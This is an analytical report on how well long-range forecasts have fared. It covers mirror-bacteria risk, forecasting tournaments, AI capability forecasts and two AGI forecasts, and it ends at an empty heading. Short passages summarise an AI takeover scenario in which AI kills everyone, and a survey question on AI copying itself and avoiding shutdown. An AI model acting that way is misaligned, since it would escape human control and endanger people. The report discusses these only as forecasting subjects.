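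### Doubts about the date, the harm and the ban

Adamala and colleagues wrote that the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. In Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025), some of the signatories told readers not to worry and pointed out that nobody has built even an ordinary bacterium from its separate parts.

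The forecast of mirror bacteria has better support than Joy's forecast that Drexler's assemblers would arrive by 2020. Ordinary bacteria show that such a cell can work, and chemists already make some of its mirror-image parts. Adamala says she can list what has to happen, and that none of it depends on a scientific breakthrough that may never come. But a list of steps is not enough to predict a date, and Jack Szostak, another signatory, allowed that the work could go faster if only a few of the steps turned out to be hard. The Straits Times reports that researchers at the University of Minnesota have since assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, in 2026, that could copy its genes, grow and divide for a few generations, though it was not alive in the usual sense. Mirror bacteria are still far enough off to be a reason for calm, and this also makes a ban easy to agree on, since hardly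 anyone would have to stop work.

The doubts about severity are more serious. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells. Some defences do not depend on handedness. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, a short introduction by a signatory and a colleague who works on the issue full time, mention that immune cells swallow latex beads and asbestos without recognising them, and that they attack what they swallow with reactive chemicals that would also damage a mirror cell.

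Cooper and Sweere reply that a germ doesn't need special equipment if it can enter through a wound and then grow. The population can grow only if it multiplies faster than it dies. A mirror population that adds 30% a day through growth and loses 20% a day to all causes gains about 10% a day and doubles in roughly a week. If the defences that still worked against it killed 40% a day, it would die out. Neither its slow growth nor its lack of enemies is enough to predict whether it would survive, and nobody knows the growth rate or the death rate.

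Much also depends on how the parts of the immune system work together. If they work side by side, those that still function can partly make up for those that don't, but if each needs a signal from the one before, a single failure can disable them all. Cooper and Sweere point to people born with defects in one part of the system, who suffer severe infections from early in life, with death rates of 40% or more despite treatment. This supports the more pessimistic view, though they concede that the comparison is imperfect because the germs that infect these patients are well equipped to attack humans, and mirror bacteria would not be.

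The remaining objection is that a ban might damage useful chemistry. Mirror molecules make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on making such molecules for research or treatment, but they want to stop anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and to consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. These measures would probably have little effect on drug chemists at first. The conflict will grow as useful research comes closer to a complete mirror cell, and scientists disagree about how far short of that research should stop. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, argued for a few narrow red lines, according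 to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The Straits Times article, whose writers helped to host a meeting on the subject, instead favors closer scrutiny at each stage.

### Where the ban stands

John Glass, a signatory, says almost everyone agrees that making mirror life is a "very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Turning this agreement into rules has been slower. The signatories planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025, and many researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that the risks would not be severe. In a Think Global Health article, some of the statement's supporters warn that scientists' self-restraint will not be enough.

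In its March 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of mirror life that can reproduce "extraordinarily high". It asked for a global forum to agree on limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium.

The firmest step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote extends the bar to the creation of mirror organisms. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write detailed guidance. According to another footnote, stopping everyone in the country from doing such research would take further legislation. Purely computational work remains legal in most cases. No binding international ban exists. Scientists and officials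 were still working on recommendations when they met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026.

### What anyone could test first

In 1974, scientists could already make the recombinant DNA they were worried about. They could test the risk by putting the feared genes into a weakened bacterium and feeding it to mice in a sealed room, which would have contained any harm. Nobody can run such a test on mirror bacteria today because nobody can make them, and making them for a test would create the danger that the test was meant to study.

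| Link | Recombinant DNA, from 1975 | Mirror bacteria, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival outside the laboratory | Volunteers swallowed the bacteria | Grow ordinary bacteria on mirror-image food |
| Harm to the host | Mice ate or received injections of bacteria carrying viral genes | Expose immune cells and animals to single mirror molecules |
| Protection from predators | Not part of the main fear | Test whether predators' enzymes can digest mirror molecules |
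| Spread | Watch for outbreaks as rules relax | Compare with invasive species; no direct test |

The first entry for mirror bacteria relies on a symmetry. An ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror-image food faces the same difficulty as a mirror bacterium surrounded by ordinary food, so scientists can measure how the ordinary one grows without making a mirror bacterium. Cooper and Sweere also cite an experiment in which a strand of mirror DNA was still readable after a year in pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. That confirms that natural enzymes cannot easily attack mirror DNA, but a living cell also has to withstand drought, cold and hunger, which kill cells of either handedness.

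Physicists were largely able to rule out a bomb igniting the atmosphere, even under worst-case assumptions. Biologists cannot rule out an ecological catastrophe this way, because assuming the worst about each step leading to it already implies that it happens.

Experiments on single links can still change the estimate, and they may lower it more than they raise it. Showing that mirror proteins escape one defence leaves the others untested. But if the defences that don't depend on handedness proved strong enough to clear mirror material on their own, there would be much less reason to fear lethal infection, though mirror bacteria might still spread in soil and water. Adamala and colleagues support this kind of research as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium or the key components for one.

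## What scored forecasts show about experts, generalists and simple rules

Nobody can yet tell whether the warning about mirror bacteria is right. Some of the older warnings can be judged, but measuring a forecaster's calibration requires many forecasts.

It can take many forecasts to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from a poorly calibrated one. Suppose that events Anna gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, while events Ben gives a 10% chance happen 20% of the time. If each makes twenty such forecasts, about two of Anna's events should happen and about four of Ben's. But four or more of Anna's would happen in 13% of such batches, and three or fewer of Ben's would happen in 41%. With 200 forecasts each, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, and chance would seldom make the two records look alike.

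### What a fair test needs

Testing the accuracy of forecasts requires recording them before the outcome, attaching a date to each, wording them so clearly that opponents would agree on who was right, and scoring all of them. Famous failures such as Rutherford's do not meet the condition that all forecasts be scored, because writers picked them for how they turned out.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for collections of forecasts that met such conditions. His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few systematic studies, commissioned another, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

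Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be marked right or wrong, because nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to mark wrong, since the figure was about 370. But even precise forecasts can be hard to check, such as one from 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, because the available sources gave no figure for that exact year.

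Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. Easy questions can make anyone look skilled, so a scorer needs a baseline, such as the answers of ordinary educated people or a straight continuation of the past trend, but few of the old forecasting exercises had one.

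Most of the old forecasters had little reason to try hard either, because nobody planned to check their answers. Where someone does check, the scoring rule should reward honesty. The Brier score is a common choice:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Reporting 0% would raise it to 0.20 and reporting 50% to 0.25, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

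The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to meeting these conditions. From the 1980s he asked experts on politics and economics precise questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years. Muehlhauser checked the results and found that accuracy declined less than he had assumed, though people often cite them as evidence that expert predictions decline to chance within five years. The "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book mostly covered only three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. In 2023 Tetlock and his colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

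### Whether and when

Studies that scored long-range forecasts of technology seem to contradict one another. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that about 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods did. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gave an average score of 76% to forecasts that looked much further ahead.

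Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use anywhere in the developed world. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

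The two studies measured different things. Fye and colleagues scored forecasts of when an event would happen, and counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain guided shell by 2020. The forecast period is 25 years, so the shell would have to appear within 7.5 years of 2020, between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it appeared in 2005, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

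The two studies' time horizons also barely overlap. Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, while every forecast in the military study was for at least twenty years ahead.

Kott and Perconti summarise two older studies that used methods closer to theirs. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) revisited eighteen developments in mental health care for which forecasters had made yes-or-no predictions in 1981.

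| Study | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | The event came near the stated date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% |
| Albright | 33 | The forecast had come true by 2000 | About 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
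| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | Yes or no was correct | 13 of 18, or 72% |

It seems that informed people can often predict what will exist in a generation but have great trouble predicting when it will arrive. However, none of the percentages measures skill alone. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the eighteen mental health questions would get at least thirteen right about one time in twenty. Fye and colleagues thought that long-range forecasts had done worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser does not find their model of guessing convincing. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but the success rate of a random date depends on the range of years the guesser draws from.

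The military score also depends on how Kott and Perconti prepared the statements. They left out vague ones and removed caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain claim that the technology would exist. Their nine statements about weapons fired at visible targets include one that electromagnetic guns would work on an aircraft and another that no ground or air platform would have them. At least one of the two had to fail, and the nine averaged 0.50. The study also came out two years before 2020, so they may have counted some technologies that arrived late in the forecast period as failures.

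Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Albright had found the same contrast and suggested that forecasters had a reliable trend to extend because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

Kott and Perconti admit a larger gap in the evidence: they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. The same gap would hide many of the missed warnings in this report, because a collection of scored forecasts covers only questions that somebody thought to ask. Nobody in 1930 predicted that refrigerants would leave the ozone layer unharmed, so a scorer would find no error to record.

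### A tournament about human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a test designed to avoid most of Muehlhauser's difficulties. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate, and the others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier short-range tournaments. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others about events as late as 2100.

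*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

Paying people for accuracy works badly when the event is human extinction, because nobody would be left to be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments were badly suited to such questions. The organisers therefore offered money for arguments that improved other people's forecasts, for correct guesses of what other participants would say, and for accuracy on short-range questions with a known answer.

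The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. People who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that their disagreement was partly about how fragile the world is in general.

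Four months of discussion brought the groups hardly any closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when no outcome could soon prove them wrong. In line with this, those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

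Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a simpler explanation from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He met nobody with much expertise in machine learning and thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

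The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common.

The question format may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it.

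Waiting for the outcome would do little to show which group's forecast was better. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the experts will have given that outcome 97% and the superforecasters 99.6%. This would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by only 99.6 ÷ 97, or about 1.03.

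### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers. Four of the 38 questions were about the abilities of AI systems. Three used standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; and QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025.

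| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On the olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Both still did terribly by the Brier score, on which lower is better. The experts scored about 0.84 and the superforecasters about 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four outcomes also have a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so the errors are weaker evidence than four unrelated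 ones would be.

On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

In each of these cases the superforecasters had expected less change than the experts. This helped them on hydrogen and carbon capture, where little changed, but hurt them on AI, which changed a great deal. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The results might have favoured the experts if the tournament had included more questions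 about AI, or the superforecasters if it had included more about green technology.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the recent trend. The no-change rule was hard to beat on carbon capture, for example, because a forecast that repeated the 2022 world figure of about 0.01 million tonnes a year would have been almost exactly right.

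Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians probably did a little better than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule. A median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it cannot remove an error that most people share. If nearly everyone expects hydrogen to get cheaper faster than it does, the median price forecast will be too low.

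### Short-range skill and long-range fear

The organisers had hoped that the scored questions would show whose view of the distant future to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by the accuracy of their forecasts for 2024 and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

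This weakens a common argument for the lower estimates, that superforecasters have a better record. It doesn't support the higher estimates either. The experts' smaller errors about AI show that they better predicted how fast it would improve, but someone can expect rapid improvement and still think people will control the result. The participants' scores were also close together and based on only 38 questions, so the tournament would probably have missed a modest connection.

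The institute had planned to use how well participants predicted each other's answers as another early sign of reliability. Those who predicted better gave lower estimates of every risk. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical view would predict well whether or not that view was correct.

The institute then looked for short-term questions that would settle the dispute over AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, its research director describes a study of 22 people, some very worried about AI and some hardly worried at all. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and said how their estimates would change if certain things happened by 2030. Learning the answer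 to the most informative question would close only about one point of the 25-point gap, on average.

Both groups would change their estimates if an independent body found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics would raise theirs tenfold, to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding.

The groups agreed about more than those figures suggest. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group thought there was an 88% chance. They put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30% and 40% respectively. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, which long-range technology forecasters have been worst at predicting.

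### Forecasts that events overtook

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether events change their minds, and it can find some errors before 2030.

The institute had to correct an early result. It had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. Readers pointed out that the survey had actually asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. That share differs from a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, but so could someone who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would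 choose it. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The institute changed the wording in November 2025.

Late that year the panel forecast the best score an AI would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader noted that the set contained only fifteen problems. The median forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so the jump was real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

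METR, a research group, measures the longest software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person takes. At a success rate of 80%, the record was 1.5 hours when a survey about this measure opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median and within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

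Events did change the panel's forecasts a little. In 2025 and 2026, the panel rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The superforecasters have now lost much of their earlier caution relative to the experts. They expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks at the 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters expected AI systems to surpass a benchmark based on superforecasters' own accuracy in 2028, and the experts expected this in 2030. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people read that result.

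The two groups still agree closely on the largest question. Both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would accept before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does accept this before 2100, the median expert expects it to happen by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The recent errors are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but those errors concern tests of coding and software, which a system could pass long before it could do every office job.

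### When "no change" becomes a bet

The no-change rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. In such cases the recent past is good evidence about the next two years. Forecasters who follow the rule also aren't swayed by persuasive stories. For example, energy news in 2022 gave many reasons to expect cheap hydrogen, and a forecaster who hadn't read them would have done better.

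With rare events, however, scoring can make the rule look better than it is. Suppose there are twenty independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of occurring in the next few years. One forecaster knows this and says 5% for each, and another says 0%. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the dangers occurs, in which case the second forecaster gets a perfect score and the first does not, although the first was right about every probability. Even over many such periods, their average Brier scores would be nearly the same, 0.0475 for the first and 0.05 for the second, although a health ministry that took the second forecaster's advice would prepare for none of the dangers.

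A forecast also depends on what the forecaster assumes will stay the same. If a quantity has doubled every year for several years, a forecaster can hold constant either its level or its rate of growth. Holding the level constant means predicting that growth will stop immediately, even though it looks cautious. Extending the trend can fail too, since growth usually slows at some point and the trend doesn't show when.

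The panel's forecasts for METR's measure combine the two assumptions. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year is about 1.2 doublings in eight months, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight is another 1.2 doublings, but the median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies at least two and a half years per doubling. Together, the medians imply that progress will slow by a factor of more than four almost as soon as 2026 ends. They come from separate answers, so few individuals may have held this exact combination of views. A shortage of chips or money could slow progress that much, but a forecaster who expects this should give a reason and a probability, as she would if she expected progress to speed up.

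## Two detailed forecasts of advanced AI and how they have fared

A panel's median forecast shows what its members expect but not why. Two groups of forecasters have published their reasoning about advanced AI in enough detail for outsiders to check it. The first, a pair, multiplied the probabilities of ten requirements for AI to take over most human work by 2043 and concluded that it almost certainly would not. The second wrote a story with dated events, in which AI far surpasses people during 2027.

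### Ten steps to 0.4%

In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043. It defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all economically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the probability at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in several forecasting competitions.

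They set a demanding standard. They took "roughly human cost" to mean $25 an hour, including a robot body where the job needs one, and they required the systems to be in wide use by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person but much more expensive would not count. They then listed ten things that all had to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last two columns of the table use invented, more optimistic estimates to show how the answer changes.

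| Step | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Somewhat higher | Higher still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 30% | 50% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Companies make enough chips and electricity | 46% | 60% | 75% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 80% | 90% |
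| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 2.5% | 11.6% |

Each figure in the "somewhat higher" column is at most 14 points above the original, but their product is six times the original product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer. For ten equally likely steps to have an even chance of all succeeding, each would need a probability of about 93%.

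### Steps that succeed together

A long list of steps can mislead if the forecaster overlooks other routes to the same result, or forgets that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Suppose that a project has five steps and that AI progress will turn out to be either fast or slow, with equal probability. Each step has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. A forecaster who doesn't know which it will be gives each step 50% and multiplies:

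0.5⁵ = 3%

But the true chance of completing all five is:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 30%

Conditional probabilities, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant to use, avoid this error. Success at the first step is strong evidence that progress is fast, so the probability of the second step rises to 82%, the third to 89%, and the last two to about 90%. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the correct 30%. The method is sound, but for each later step the forecaster has to imagine a world in which every earlier step has already succeeded.

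Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided both errors. They described the steps in general terms so that the list would cover many possible designs. Their one firm technical assumption was that AI would run on electrically powered transistor chips from expensive factories. They also say that several of their conditional estimates differ from their unconditional ones. They expect that in a world close to transformative AI, companies would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but governments would regulate more heavily, and countries that fear being left behind would be more ready to go to war. If they are right, dependence between steps doesn't always raise the final figure.

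The defence is weaker for their estimate of running costs. They guessed that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AI would need within a factor of 10,000 of this. They judged computer hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve by a factor of 100 at most. Hardware would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so AI would have to manage with a thousandth of the brain's computation. A bell curve over the powers of ten gives this a probability of about 17%, close to their estimate of 16%.

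In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Kokotajlo recalls objecting that their estimate of the computation was far too high, at 8 to 10 powers of ten above what GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, needed to run. Lowering the middle of the bell curve by a factor of 10,000 raises the chance of meeting the cost target to 63%. Less computation also requires fewer chips, so the 46% for chips and electricity should rise too, perhaps to 90%. Changing this one disputed quantity would raise the final answer from 0.4% to about 3%.

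Even if the 0.4% estimate is right, it is little reassurance about the dangers of AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish a disaster caused by one extraordinary act, such as an AI designing a deadly virus, from one caused by AI doing ordinary work on a huge scale. The hourly cost matters only for the second kind, which is the only kind their estimate covers. They agree that AGI could threaten humanity's existence and deserves concern today, and they think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

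### What the first three years can test

None of the ten steps has to be complete before 2043, but some of the evidence behind the estimates is already out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars, the earliest from 1940, and marked 27 as too optimistic. They doubted that AI drivers would match human drivers in quality and cost even by 2043. In spring 2025 the American company Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. That weakens the example, although a service in a few cities does not show that the cars can drive anywhere or cost less than a human driver. The old predictions still support the finding that forecasters are better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when.

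Robots have also improved. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that robots controlled by neural networks struggled to shuffle across a room. Such robots can now run. But nobody sells a cheap robot that can do most physical jobs, which their list requires.

The cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability has fallen steeply. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, on a standard exam fell about 280-fold in two years. This shows that software can save much computation, but GPT-3.5 could not do most people's jobs, and the price of a model that can is still unknown.

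No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI progress since 2023, but this is weak evidence. If a 30% risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over the period to 2043, about 26% would remain for the years ahead. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected the risk of war to grow as AGI approached.

### A story set in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a single future in detail. In 2025, a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. It uses their successors to speed up its own research, and by early 2027 they can do all its programming. Later that year they help create superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

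Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and published an earlier forecast in 2021, covering the five years to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander praises the 2021 forecast's accuracy and lists some errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as forecast. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than forecast, and the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he is a co-author of *AI 2027*.

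The group made several claims for the scenario, some stronger than others. On the website, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and described the scenario as their best guess about what superhuman AI would look like. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* pointed out a footnote in which they explained that the scenario was something like their mode, the single most likely outcome, and that their median dates were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less has 2027 as her mode, but still thinks there is an 80% chance of some other year.

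In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, as the conjunction rule implies, but thought a specific hypothesis could be worth working through even if unlikely. The group compared its work to a military exercise about an invasion of Taiwan, which officers may find useful without thinking an invasion likely. This is a good defence of writing the scenario, but the year in its title makes it easy to read as a prediction, and almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

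### How the timeline model works

The group supported the story with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that could do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model projects forward the length of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR. That length starts at 15 minutes in early 2025 and first doubles after 4.5 months.

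Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who made the main forecasts, disagreed about how long the tasks had to become. Jurkovic put the threshold for a superhuman coder at one and a half months of human work, and Lifland at ten years. Each also gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In one, every doubling takes the same time. In the other, which they called superexponential, every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take:

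4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

The table gives the waiting times from April 2025, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Length of task required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months (early 2029) | 29 months (autumn 2027) |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months (spring 2031) | 37 months (spring 2028) |

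The model then brings these dates forward because better AI should speed up AI research. The forecasters ran it many times, drawing the inputs from a range of values, to produce a spread of dates. In their preferred version, they first estimated when AI would match leading experts on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks made by METR, and then added time for the differences between such tests and real work.

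### The critique and the replies

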